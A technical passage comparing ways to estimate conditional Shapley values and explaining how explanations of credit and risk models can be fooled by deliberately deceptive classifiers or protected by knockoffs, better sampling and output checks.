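The drug survey is the most informative row because exact matching gives an estimate of the lowest achievable error, 0.0436. Subtracting this from a method's error gives its mean squared error in v(S) itself, which is 0.0198 for marginal sampling, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0005 for the surrogate. Since the model's output is a probability, the typical errors in v(S) are about 14, 10 and 2 percentage points. The autoencoder removed only about half of marginal sampling's squared error. The lowest achievable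 error is unknown for the other three data sets, so we can use their scores to rank the methods but not to measure how close any of them is to the true v(S).

The surrogate was also more stable. Across ten training runs of each method, the standard deviation of the error was at most 0.0002 for the surrogate and up to 0.0009 for the autoencoder. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations for similar precision, since it outputs v(S) directly instead of averaging over samples. But the analyst has to train a new surrogate for every model.

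### Can a surrogate be too flexible?

Yeh and colleagues point out a flaw in this argument for surrogates. The derivation averages over the true data distribution, but the surrogate learns from a finite data set. They prove that the function with the lowest error on that data set is the matching estimate. If only one person in the training data has an income of 31,417, the surrogate gets the lowest error by returning the model's prediction for that person whenever it receives "income 31,417". If all values are unique, it does this for every coalition, and every feature gets equal credit again.

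In practice, regularisation, which is anything that stops a model from fitting its training data exactly, prevents this. For example, an analyst can use a network too small to store a separate output for every income, or stop training when the error on held-out data begins to rise. The surrogate then has to produce similar outputs for similar incomes, which has much the same effect as the kernel method's weighting of near matches. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly regularised surrogate need not collapse.

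The test errors suggest that Frye and colleagues' surrogates had not collapsed. The drug survey can't test this, because exact matching is the right answer there. But abalone measurements are continuous, and the surrogate predicted the model's output for new animals better than the autoencoder did, which would be unlikely if it had merely memorised the training animals. So the objection applies to a limiting case that a well-tuned surrogate doesn't reach. It does show that the squared-error loss alone doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and that the result depends on how the analyst restricts the surrogate.

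Yeh and colleagues also note that the surrogate learns only from the model's outputs at the training points, so changes to the model between those points affect the true conditional expectation but not the surrogate. They found that someone can tamper with the surrogate's training without raising its error much.

### Which method is most accurate?

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* tested these methods and many others. Its authors include Aas and Jullum, so some of the methods were their own. They first generated data with eight normally distributed features and trained models of increasing complexity on 1,000 rows. Because they knew the distribution, they could compute the true conditional Shapley values and compare them with each method's estimates for 250 predictions.

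The methods that assumed a normal distribution were the most accurate in most of these tests because the assumption was true. When the data came from a skewed distribution instead, the Gaussian method became less accurate, and VAEAC came second to a method that assumed that distribution. Marginal sampling did well when the features were independent but was often the worst method when they were strongly correlated.

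The study also included separate regression, which trains a different regression model for each coalition. It became more accurate relative to the other methods as the correlations grew. It did best when the regression models had the same form as the model they were explaining, such as random forests predicting the output of a random forest.

For real data, the researchers used the same kind of squared error as Frye and colleagues. In their simulations, ranking the methods by this error had given nearly the same order as ranking them by their true errors. The table below shows some of the results. Scores are comparable only within a column because the scales differ between data sets.

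| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Red wine | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 8.68 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Kernel | 1.54 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.22 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate random forests | 1.24 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.17 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
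| Neural surrogate, Frye's design | 1.24 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
| Neural surrogate, revised | 1.17 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

Projection pursuit regression adds up several smooth curves, each applied to a weighted combination of the features. The abalone model was of this type and the wine model was a random forest, so the best scores in those columns fit the pattern from the simulations. The Gaussian copula did well on abalone despite its trouble with the smallest animals. But a bad assumption about the distribution can cause large errors. A method that assumed a Burr distribution, which suits skewed positive quantities, had an error of 5.64 on the same data.

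The surrogate results conflict with Frye and colleagues' table. Their design did worse than marginal sampling on the wine data and had twice its error on census income, although Frye and colleagues had found an improvement on data from the same 1994 census. The two experiments explained different kinds of model, and the comparative study used its own implementation of the surrogate. It also weighted all coalitions equally when scoring, whereas Frye's design trains on coalitions in the proportions given by Shapley's formula. This difference in weighting can't fully explain the conflict, because the revised surrogate trained on all coalitions equally often and still did slightly worse than marginal sampling on the census data. The numerical features in that data have almost no correlation with one another, so a conditional method has less room to improve on marginal sampling. A poorly fitted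 surrogate can therefore estimate the conditional values less accurately than a method that ignores the dependence between features.

Accurate estimates can also take a lot of computing time. On the census data, the separate random forests took 98 days of processor time and VAEAC took five and a half days. On abalone, the projection pursuit regressions matched the accuracy of the revised neural surrogate in about two minutes, while the surrogate needed nearly four days. Regression methods use most of their time for training and then produce explanations almost instantly, whereas sampling methods must rerun the model for every explanation. In one simulation, drawing 250 samples for each of 254 coalitions and 250 predictions required 15,875,000 model runs.

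The study recommends a parametric method if the analyst knows roughly how the data are distributed. Otherwise it suggests VAEAC or another generative method, or separate regressions that resemble the model. One generative method, conditional inference trees, divides the training rows into groups with similar known features and samples the missing ones from the applicant's group. It needs a new tree for each coalition, and the researchers judged it too slow for the census data.

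A newer approach avoids most of the training. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. TabPFN takes a table of training rows along with new rows and predicts the outcomes for the new rows in a single pass, without retraining. An analyst can run one regression per coalition by giving it different columns. Olsen and Christensen extended the earlier comparison and found that TabPFN was the most accurate method in most cases. In the others, it was only slightly worse than the best method and took a fraction of the time. Tree-based regressions kept a small advantage for models whose output changes in jumps, and the Gaussian methods kept theirs on normally distributed data.

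They also tried using TabPFN as a single surrogate for all coalitions. The version they used accepts about 50,000 training rows, so with eight features each coalition gets fewer than 200 rows. They tested only data sets with few enough features to go through every coalition, so the results do not show how well the method works with hundreds of features.

### Knockoffs

*Unfooling SHAP and SAGE* (Blesch, Wright and Watson, 2023) proposes filling in the missing features with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features. This produces realistic inputs without estimating a distribution for each coalition. The method is meant to protect explanations against deceptive models, and for that the inputs only have to be realistic.

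Imagine a table with the original features X in its left half and their knockoffs X̃ in its right half. The knockoffs are valid if swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of the whole table unchanged:

(X, X̃) with the features in A swapped has the same distribution as (X, X̃), for every set A.

The knockoffs must also carry no information about the outcome beyond what the original features carry. Creating them without using the outcome ensures this.

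If the analyst swaps each feature outside a coalition S with its knockoff, the left half of the table contains the original values for S and knockoffs for everything else. Since swapping doesn't change the distribution, these mixed rows have the same distribution as real data. The swap property holds for every set of features, so the analyst can draw the knockoffs once and use them for all coalitions.

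The loan applicant's knockoff debts are as strongly correlated with her income as her real debts are, whereas debts from a randomly chosen row have no correlation with it.

To achieve this, the knockoff generator has to use all of her real values. Even when only her income counts as known, her knockoff debts depend on her actual rent, age and debts, which are supposed to be missing. The value function is therefore

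v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X̃_rest) | X = x ],

which conditions on the complete input x, whereas a conditional Shapley value conditions only on X_S = x_S. Because of this extra information, the filled-in values vary too little and stay too close to the real ones. Blesch and colleagues expect the resulting Shapley values to be smaller as a consequence, and also less variable.

In the extreme case, each knockoff is an exact copy of its feature, which satisfies the swap property. But filling in the missing features with these copies always recreates the original input, so v(S) equals f(x) for every coalition S and every Shapley value is zero. Useful knockoffs therefore have to differ from the originals as much as the swap property allows.

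Knockoffs can also change the total. For the loan applicant, marginal and conditional credits both add up to −0.40. Knockoff values instead add up to the difference between her prediction and the average prediction over her own knockoffs. If that average were 0.45, they would add up to −0.25. Knockoffs are thus a third reference distribution with realistic inputs, not a fast approximation to conditional values.

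### Path-dependent Tree SHAP

The path-dependent version of Tree SHAP explains a decision tree without background data. To compute v(S), it sends the input down the tree. At a split on a feature in S, it takes the branch that fits the feature's value. At a split on any other feature, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training rows at that split that went down it. These shares reflect some of the dependence between features, which is why people have taken the result for a conditional value.

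But the shares depend only on the splits higher up the tree. In the 100-row example, model f returns x₁, so a tree with a single split on x₁ can represent it. If only x₂ is known, the algorithm averages the two branches with equal weight and gets 0.5, which is the marginal answer, not the conditional answer of 0.98. Another tree could split on x₂ first and then on x₁ in both branches, and give the same output as the first tree for every input. If x₂ is known to be 1, the algorithm follows that branch, where x₁ is 1 in 49 of the 50 rows, and gets 0.98. The credit for x₂ at the input (1, 1) is therefore 0 with the first tree and 0.24 with the second, although the two trees compute the same function on the same data. Marginal Shapley values must be the same for both trees, and so must conditional ones.

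Frye and colleagues compared the algorithm with exact matching on the drug survey. The algorithm's results roughly followed the marginal values, but it gave more credit to the most predictive feature and somewhat less to the others. Trees tend to split on the most predictive features first, and the algorithm favours features with early splits.

### Software and confidence intervals

Most software still computes only marginal values. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, reviewed the main packages, including SHAP's own library, and found that only shapiq offered a general method for conditional values, a simple tree-based regression. They also say that path-dependent Tree SHAP tries to estimate conditional values but is often severely biased. Their own package, shapr, is written in R and has a Python version. It includes the kernel, Gaussian, copula, conditional-tree and VAEAC methods,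 along with separate and surrogate regression.

The package saves time by sampling coalitions in pairs, where each coalition is matched with the one that contains all the other features. It also corrects the weights for the chance that a coalition appears in the sample. With both changes, it matches the accuracy of standard Kernel SHAP using 5% to 50% as many coalitions. The package can keep adding coalitions until the estimates stabilize.

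The package reports a standard deviation for each Shapley value, but this covers only the uncertainty from sampling coalitions. If the analyst has chosen the Gaussian method for data that are far from normal, sampling more coalitions will shrink the standard deviation without correcting the error from that choice. The package also reports the squared-error score, which helps the analyst choose between methods.

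Confidence intervals that cover the other sources of error have only begun to appear. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* describes a method for global Shapley values that measure how much knowing each feature reduces the squared error of v(S) as a forecast of the model's output. The method fits a copula to two thirds of the data and computes the values on the remaining third, repeating this so that each third is held out once. Averaging a limited number of samples normally inflates the squared error, so the method splits the samples in half, computes the forecast error from each half and multiplies the two errors instead of squaring one.

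With 500 rows of independent features, between 91% and 96% of the method's 95% intervals contained the true value. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the figures for those features fell to 73% and 68%, and more data did not raise them. In another test, the figures were 80% and 88% for two features whose dependence the Gaussian copula could not represent. So the intervals are least reliable for strongly correlated features, for which the choice between marginal and conditional values matters most. For correlations of about 0.9 and above, the paper recommends reporting one value for the whole group of correlated features, or estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The intervals apply only to averages over a data set, so they don't measure the uncertainty in the explanation of the loan applicant's own prediction.

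## Do conditional explanations expose models that marginal explanations fail to expose?

Two models that give the same output wherever data occur have identical conditional explanations. For any coalition S, a model's conditional v(S) is its average output for people who share the known values of the features in S. Both models give each of these people the same output, so their averages are equal. Shapley's formula depends on the model only through v, so each feature gets the same Shapley value from both models.

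Changing a model's outputs off the manifold therefore can't alter its conditional explanation. Suppose one bank's model openly rejects women, while a second bank's model makes the same decision for every real applicant but gives harmless-looking outputs for unrealistic inputs. If the first model's conditional explanation reveals the influence of sex, the second model's does too.

Marginal explanations offer no such guarantee. Suppose a form asks for sex and title. Half of the applicants are men, every man's title is "Mr" and every woman's is "Ms". The model outputs 1 for men and 0 for women. Its outputs for a man titled "Ms" and a woman titled "Mr" never affect a real decision, because there are no such applicants. Call these two outputs a and b. For a male applicant, the value functions are:

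| Known features | Conditional v | Marginal v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sex only | 1 | (1 + a)/2 |
| Title only | 1 | (1 + b)/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Whatever a and b are, the model approves every man and rejects every woman, and averaging over the two orders gives sex a conditional value of 0.25. Its marginal value is (1 + a − b)/4, which is 0.5, the entire gap between this applicant's output and the average, when a is 1 and b is 0, but 0 when a is 0 and b is 1. If the output is a score with no upper or lower limit, the marginal value of sex can be any number.

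A drawback of this guarantee is that conditional values also credit features the model doesn't use. The model with a = 0 and b = 1 returns only the title, yet sex still gets 0.25. Whether the model uses sex or title would hardly matter to the rejected women, but a non-zero conditional value for sex is only a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that the model uses sex.

### Removing sex without changing the predictions

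Few data sets contain a perfect copy of sex, but other features together may reveal it. Frye and colleagues describe this using constraints of the form Ψ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. Real data satisfy n − d of these constraints when n features depend on d hidden variables. Since Ψ is zero for every real person, adding it to one of the model's inputs doesn't change the prediction for any real person. For example, age plus year of birth minus the current year is zero for everyone, ignoring whether this year's birthday has passed. Subtracting this quantity from age leaves the current year minus the year of birth, so a model that uses age can be changed to make the same predictions without the age column.

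Any of the n − d constraints can be applied to any of the n inputs, so Frye and colleagues calculate that each model belongs to an n(n − d)-dimensional family of models that behave identically on the data. Their census data had 13 features, and their autoencoder worked best with eight hidden variables. If d is eight, the family has 65 dimensions. All its members have the same conditional explanation, but their marginal explanations can differ.

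Now suppose that x₁ is sex, and that one of the constraints can be solved for it, so that x₁ = Ψ̃(x₂, …, xₙ). Substituting this into the model f gives

f̃(x₂, …, xₙ) = f( Ψ̃(x₂, …, xₙ), x₂, …, xₙ ).

The new model infers a person's sex from the other features. Overwriting the sex column never changes its output, so the marginal value of sex is exactly zero for everyone. But it makes the same prediction as f for every real person, and Frye and colleagues conclude that it has the same gender bias.

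Janzing et al. would call the zero correct, since the model doesn't respond to its sex input. But the zero would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the bank treats men and women differently.

Real data seldom allow an exact substitution. In the census records, "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex, but "unmarried" does not. A model without the sex column can therefore match the original for most people but not all, so the proof that the two models have identical explanations no longer applies exactly.

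### A census model that stopped responding to sex

Frye and colleagues tested such a case on the records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict from the 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The network was right 85% of the time, compared with 76% for always guessing the lower income. They then adjusted the network to suppress its dependence on the sex feature. The adjusted network was just as accurate and made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people.

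The global marginal Shapley value of sex was zero for the adjusted network. The global conditional Shapley values were similar across the two networks, so sex still received credit in the adjusted one.

The theory did not guarantee this result. If two models' outputs differ on only 1.5% of the data, their conditional Shapley values can differ by at most 0.03 on average. But the networks' 98.5% agreement presumably refers to the predicted income class, whereas the Shapley values divide up a probability. Two networks can both predict a low income, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.6, so their explanations could have differed by more than 0.03 on average.

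The estimation method also made the test more demanding. The researchers used their autoencoder, so they ran both networks on generated people, some of whom may have been unrealistic. A surrogate model would have learned only from the networks' outputs for real people. Those outputs were probably very similar between the two networks, so similar explanations would have been less surprising.

The autoencoder's estimates of v(S) were also fairly rough. Its squared error on the census data was 0.0050 higher than the surrogate's, and at least that much must have come from estimation mistakes, which corresponds to a typical mistake of at least seven percentage points. Sex still received credit, which suggests that this use of conditional values doesn't require very precise estimates.

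However, the experiment used one pair of networks on one data set, and the researchers compared the explanations on a bar chart without measuring how similar they were. They also did not include a network trained without the sex column, which would have shown how much credit sex gets merely because it is related to marital status, occupation and the other features.

### Models that treat unrealistic inputs differently

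Unlike the adjusted census network, a deceptive model has a separate rule for unrealistic inputs. It relies on the sensitive feature for real data and on something harmless for inputs it classifies as unrealistic. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that marginal SHAP explanations of discriminatory models could be made to look innocuous.

Blesch and colleagues tested whether knockoffs, their realistic synthetic copies of the features, would expose such a model on the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants. Their deceptive model used only gender for inputs it classified as real, and only loan payments as a percentage of income for inputs it classified as unrealistic. It classified every real applicant in the test as real, so it judged all of them on gender alone.

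The researchers explained the model's outputs for 99 test applicants and counted how often each feature ranked in the top three. In the marginal explanations, the loan percentage appeared to be the most important feature. When they instead filled in the missing features from ten knockoffs per applicant, the explanations revealed the importance of gender in most cases.

Another experiment tested SAGE, a global Shapley value that measures how much each feature reduces a model's prediction error. The simulated data had 1,000 rows and four normally distributed features, with the same correlation between every pair. This correlation was varied from 0 to 0.9. For real rows, the sensitive feature mattered most to the deceptive model, so a correct explanation would rank it first. Over 500 repetitions, marginal SAGE failed to do so at correlations of 0.5 and above, whereas knockoff SAGE ranked the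 sensitive feature first at every correlation.

Correlation determines how much splices stand out. In these data, the difference between two features with correlation ρ has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, two features differ by more than 1 in only 2.5% of real rows. If a splice takes them from different rows, they are independent and differ by more than 1 in 48% of cases. At a correlation of 0.5, they differ by that much in 32% of real rows and 48% of splices. If the features are independent, the rate is 48% for both, so a deceptive model can't use this difference to detect splices. Replacing one of the two features with a valid knockoff preserves their correlation, so at a correlation of 0.9 the rate stays at 2.5%.

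These models were designed to recognise marginal samples, which may explain why they failed to recognise knockoffs, so Blesch and colleagues also tested deceptive models adapted to knockoffs. Some still used gender for nearly all real applicants, and their knockoff explanations ranked gender as highly important. Others made the loan percentage look most important, but they misclassified many real applicants as unrealistic and did not use gender to judge those applicants, which removed much of the bias they were meant to hide.

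This trade-off follows from the definition of a knockoff. Inputs completed with valid knockoffs have the same distribution as real applicants. If a deceptive model classifies 10% of real applicants as unrealistic, it will on average classify 10% of the completed inputs as unrealistic, and the other 90% of the outputs in the explanation will reflect its biased rule. To make most of the explanation's outputs harmless, the model would have to treat most real applicants harmlessly. This holds only on average, so knockoffs give little protection against a model that applies its biased rule only where data are rare.

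Blesch and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that only a fair model can pass an audit that uses knockoff explanations. Their conclusion assumes that the knockoffs are valid, but in practice analysts have to estimate them, and a deceptive model could exploit the errors. They acknowledge another weakness, which is that adding features correlated with the sensitive feature could reduce that feature's apparent importance.

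### Knockoffs as a substitute for conditional values

Neither test computed a conditional Shapley value. Blesch and colleagues needed only realistic inputs for their purpose, but their results don't show whether the kernel, copula or autoencoder methods produce realistic enough inputs on real data. They considered earlier papers to have "merely" acknowledged that conditional values might protect against deception.

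The simulation also favoured knockoffs, because the features were normally distributed and the method for generating the knockoffs assumed a normal distribution. The German Credit test didn't have this advantage, but it used only one small data set. The biased rule in that test also used a single feature. A model that gives gender a small role among twenty other features would be harder to expose, even if nobody had tried to hide anything.

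Knockoffs also differ from conditional values when a model uses other features in place of sex. To measure what sex adds to a coalition, the analyst swaps the real sex entry for its knockoff, leaves the rest of the input unchanged, and compares the model's two outputs. If the model doesn't read the sex column, the outputs are the same and sex gets no credit. Knockoffs would therefore give sex almost no credit in the adjusted census network, as marginal values did, although conditional values still gave it credit.

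In the example with sex and title, knockoffs reveal even less. Swapping one feature with its knockoff must never produce a man titled "Ms", so the only valid knockoff of each feature is an exact copy. Every Shapley value is then zero, even for the model that returns sex directly. The knockoff tests are therefore evidence about models that behave differently on unrealistic inputs. The census test is the only evidence here about models that infer sex from other features.

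### Generating more realistic samples

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, replaced the usual samples in three explanation methods with the output of data generators trained on the same data. Two of the methods were SHAP and IME, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling algorithm. The third was LIME, which is not a Shapley method. It adds random noise to an input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.

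The researchers used German Credit and two other data sets. COMPAS contains the criminal histories and risk scores of 6,172 defendants in Florida, with race as the sensitive feature. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities by 100 features, and its sensitive feature is the percentage of white residents. The researchers also gave the deceptive models access to the same generators, which made the test more realistic than if the models could recognise only the standard samples. They then counted how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first.

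SHAP worked best with a generator made of random decision trees, but it still exposed the deceptive models less reliably than LIME did with a good generator. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that this was because of how their version of SHAP builds its data points. It generates complete points near the applicant, then combines some of each point's values with some of hers. If the generated points aren't close enough to her, the combined points are still unrealistic.

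The choice of generator mattered a great deal. An autoencoder made LIME easier to deceive than its usual random noise did, probably because the researchers had not found good settings for it. On Communities and Crime, even the better generators did little to protect LIME. Many of that data set's features are percentages of the same population, such as the shares of different ethnic groups, which must add up to 100%. The researchers think the generators failed to learn such strict relationships, whereas the deceptive models could detect when an input violated them. Blesch and colleagues similarly object that the whole approach lacks theoretical guarantees and depends on how well the generator fits.

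IME's result complicates the case against marginal values. IME splices data points like any marginal calculation, yet it was the most robust of the three methods even without a generator, possibly because it takes the missing values from real data points. SHAP, in these tests, took them from cluster centres, which are averages of groups of data points. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja note that a cluster centre may not be a valid data point, so inputs built from it could be especially easy to recognise. Blesch and colleagues also used ten cluster centres for their marginal explanations, so their tests may exaggerate how easily a deceptive model can fool marginal Shapley values computed from real rows.

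Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also point out that a few explanations ranking race first would be enough to alert an auditor, even if others are wrong. This is reasonable if honest models rarely produce such explanations, but their test of deception did not measure how often that happens. They recommend legally requiring owners of sensitive models to give inspectors access to the training data. An auditor using conditional methods needs something similar, because estimating which inputs are realistic requires a representative sample of real ones.

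Other researchers have modified the sampling differently. Neighborhood SHAP fills in missing features from people who resemble the one being explained. CLIME, a variant of LIME, uses constraints written by an expert and works only with discrete data. EMaP changes inputs in directions chosen to preserve the shape of the data. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) reports that all three help against deceptive models, but that it is unclear whether Neighborhood SHAP's explanations keep the properties of ordinary SHAP.

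### Checking the model's outputs

Carmichael and Scheirer propose a different defence, which keeps the usual samples but looks for suspicious outputs. The auditor first collects real inputs and the model's decisions on them. For each artificial input, she finds the most similar real inputs and separates those with the same decision from those with the opposite one. The score of the artificial input is

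d_other / (d_same + d_other),

where d_same and d_other are the typical distances to the two groups. Suppose the model rejects an artificial applicant. If the rejected applicants nearby are at a distance of 1 and the approved ones at a distance of 3, the score is 0.75 and the decision looks normal. If the distances are the other way round, the score is 0.25 and the decision looks out of place. A deceptive model tends to produce low scores because it judges artificial applicants by a different rule from the real people around them.

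To test a whole model, the auditor compares the scores of artificial inputs with those of real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer tried this on eight models across the same three data sets, using a measure that rises as the artificial inputs score worse. With SHAP's samples, the measure was between −0.05 and 0.00 for the three non-deceptive models and between 0.12 and 0.25 for the five deceptive ones. With LIME's samples, it barely separated the two groups, with a highest value of 0.11 for the non-deceptive models and a lowest value of 0.12 for the deceptive ones.

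An auditor would have to choose the cut-off in advance, and eight models are too few to show where it should be. All eight also followed simple rules. A complex neural network may behave erratically on spliced inputs even if nobody designed it to, and this method could then raise a false alarm.

The auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation, by discarding artificial inputs with low scores and drawing new ones until she has enough. Carmichael and Scheirer computed the rank correlation between each feature's importance in the explanation and whether the model really used it. When the model uses only one of many features, this correlation is well below 1 even for a perfect explanation, so only the differences are informative. On German Credit, SHAP's correlation was 0.24 for the model with no deception and 0.12 for the deceptive one. Replacing the low-scoring inputs raised the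 deceptive model's correlation to 0.27. On COMPAS, the deception lowered the correlation only from 0.29 to 0.24, and the repair raised it to between 0.26 and 0.28.

This defence needs only the model's final decisions and a sample of real data, not an estimate of any conditional distribution. It can also warn the auditor that a model is behaving deceptively. A conditional explanation can't, because it is identical for a deceptive model and an openly biased one that make the same decisions on real data.

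### Recent alternatives to Shapley values

Two defences from 2025 and 2026 also avoid conditional sampling. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, first repeated part of Slack and colleagues' work on COMPAS, with nearly identical results. They found that SHAP starts to fail against models that recognise artificial inputs only moderately well, but gets worse gradually, while LIME fails only against models that recognise them better, and then abruptly. They therefore multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score.

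On COMPAS, the combined score's accuracy stayed above 0.8 against models that would already have misled SHAP to some extent, then declined gradually. But Chauhan and colleagues did not test it against a model designed to deceive the combination, and they acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison with LIME and SHAP. Multiplying the scores is also hard to justify, because if either method gives race a score of zero, the product is zero, however large the other score is. The products also don't add up to the model's prediction, so they lose one of the main advantages of Shapley values.

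Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid artificial inputs altogether. Their method fits a simple formula to the outputs that the model has already produced for real data:

f(x) ≈ G + Σ h_j(x_j),

where the sum runs over whichever features are known, G is the forecast when none are, and h_j(x_j) is the amount by which learning the value of feature j should change it. For yes-or-no decisions, the formula also converts the total into a probability. During fitting, the method hides random sets of features, much as Frye and colleagues did when they trained their surrogate. The importance of a feature is simply h_j(x_j).

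The method never runs the model on new inputs, so two models that agree on the available data give it the same information, even if they differ off the manifold. Exact conditional values provide the same guarantee, but here it doesn't depend on an accurate estimate of how the features are distributed. The auditor can also include a feature that the model doesn't receive. Rawal and colleagues used this to check whether a language model's screening of CVs was related to the candidates' race, gender or political views.

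The method was tested on German Credit, COMPAS and Communities and Crime, with deceptive models designed to fool either SHAP or LIME. In each of the ten experiments, it ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of explanations, and in six experiments it did so in all of them. SHAP and LIME ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of explanations in all but one of their experiments, and in that one they still ranked a decoy feature first more often.

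These results are strong, but the task suited the method. For real data, each deceptive model followed a simple rule based on the sensitive feature alone. A sum of separate effects can easily represent such a rule, but it can't represent interactions between features. Suppose a model approves young men and older women and rejects everyone else, and the four groups are equally large. Half of the men and half of the women are approved, so sex alone doesn't help predict the decision, and neither does age alone. The formula would give both features an importance of zero. For an approved applicant, a conditional Shapley value would give each of them 0.25, because it also includes what each feature adds once the other is known.

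## When can a conditional explanation still be manipulated?

Two models are guaranteed to have the same conditional explanations only if they give the same output for every input that can occur and the analyst knows the exact conditional distribution. In practice, altering a model off the manifold usually changes a few real decisions too, and the analyst must estimate the distribution from data that someone else may have supplied. Even with a fixed model and an exact distribution, a small edit to the input can change the explanation.

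### Models that agree on most of the data

Let D(x) be the absolute difference between the outputs of two models, f₁ and f₂, for the input x. For a person with known values x_S, the two conditional value functions differ by the average of f₁ − f₂ over everyone who shares those values. An average can't be larger in size than the average of the absolute values, so

|v₁(S) − v₂(S)| ≤ E[ D(X) | X_S = x_S ].

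The right-hand side is the average difference between the models within one group of people. Averaging it over the whole population counts each group in proportion to its size, which gives the average difference over all the data:

average of |v₁(S) − v₂(S)| ≤ E[ D(X) ].

If the models' outputs differ by 0.001 on average, then on average v(S) differs by at most 0.001 for any coalition S, and a Shapley value differs by at most 0.002.

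The limit for a single person is much weaker. If the features are discrete, the people who share x_S make up a fraction P(x_S) of the population. The differences within this group can't add up to more than the differences in the whole population, so

|v₁(S) − v₂(S)| ≤ E[ D(X) ] / P(x_S).

The limit is twice the average difference between the models for a value that half the population has, and 1,000 times the average difference for a value that one person in 1,000 has. For the rarer value, an average difference of 0.001 allows v(S) to change by 1, the entire range of a probability.

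Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 is a lighthouse keeper, and half of the applicants in every occupation are women. One model approves all men and rejects all women. A second model does the same, except that it also rejects male lighthouse keepers, so the two models disagree about one applicant in 2,000. Both reject a female lighthouse keeper. When only her occupation is known, v is 0.5 for the first model and 0 for the second. This difference of 0.5 is the largest the formula allows, 0.0005/0.001. The conditional value of her sex goes from −0.5 in the first model to about −0.25 in the second, and the value of her occupation goes from 0 to about −0.25.

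The new explanation is accurate, because the second model treats male and female lighthouse keepers alike. But it makes her sex look half as important as before, even though the bank still rejects every woman and approves nearly every man. To make this change, the bank has to reject some men it would otherwise have approved, and the explanations for applicants in other occupations hardly change.

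Combinations of several values are often rare even when the individual values are not. If three features are independent and each of a person's values is shared by 10% of the population, only one person in 1,000 has all three. The limit for a single person is therefore rarely useful once a coalition contains several features. The average limit still restricts how many people's explanations can change. If v(S) changes by at most 0.001 on average, it can change by 0.1 or more for at most 1% of people. An auditor who examines many explanations is much harder to mislead than an applicant who sees only her own.

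*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for squared differences. If we square the change in each feature's conditional Shapley value, add up the squares and average the total over the data, the average is at most E[ D(X)² ], however many features there are.

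They also show that marginal values have no such limit if, roughly speaking, splicing can make some combinations of two features arbitrarily more common than they are in the data. In one of their examples, two features are nearly equal because each is the same standard normal variable plus a little independent noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the model is 10(x₁ − x₂), the output is typically about 0.14 from zero. Yet the marginal values are 10x₁ and −10x₂, which are typically around 10 in size and nearly cancel. A model that always outputs zero would behave almost identically on the data, but its marginal values would be zero.

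This instability can arise without any dishonesty. Miroshnikov and his co-authors point out that many different models can fit the same data well, so a company that periodically retrains its model may find that the marginal explanations have changed considerably. This matters to lenders such as Discover Financial Services, where they worked, because American lenders have to tell rejected applicants the reasons for the decision.

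Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, limited the largest possible change instead of the average one. For any region R of the input space, they prove that

|v₁(S) − v₂(S)| ≤ D_R × Q + 2B × (1 − Q).

D_R is the largest difference between the models' outputs inside R, Q is the probability that a completed input falls in R, and B is the largest absolute value either model can output. With conditional sampling, completed inputs always lie on the data manifold. If R is the manifold, Q is 1, so v(S) can change by at most the largest difference between the models on real data. With marginal sampling, the limit is the largest difference anywhere in the input space.

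The formula also covers models whose outputs differ for some real people. For the lighthouse keeper, let R contain everyone except her male colleagues. The models give identical outputs inside R, so D_R is 0. If only her occupation is known, half of the completed inputs describe men, so Q is 0.5 and the formula limits the change to 1. The actual change was 0.5. The limit is twice as large because it covers outputs anywhere between −B and B, whereas these models' outputs are never negative.

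Lin and colleagues compared two logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability, on four normally distributed features, the first two of which were correlated. One model had the weights 5, 0, 3 and 1, and the other had 0, 5, 3 and 1, so each used only one of the correlated features. When the correlation was 1, the models agreed on all the data, and their conditional Shapley values were almost identical, but their marginal values could be far apart. At lower correlations, the models disagreed more often, and the advantage of conditional values shrank. The researchers used the exact conditional distributions, so estimation errors did not affect these results.

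### Inputs that are possible but rare

Yeh and colleagues studied changes to a model in regions where data are scarce but not absent. They call a value function strongly T-robust if, for any two models and any data density p,

max |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| p(x) ≤ ε implies |v₁(S) − v₂(S)| ≤ Tε for every coalition S,

where the maximum is over all inputs x and T is a fixed number. The condition allows larger changes to the model where the density is lower. If ε is 0.01, the outputs may differ by 0.01 where the density is 1, and by 1 where it is 0.01. The limit on v has to hold for every input that someone might want explained, however unusual it is.

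Conditional values do not meet this standard for any T. Written out in full, the conditional value function is

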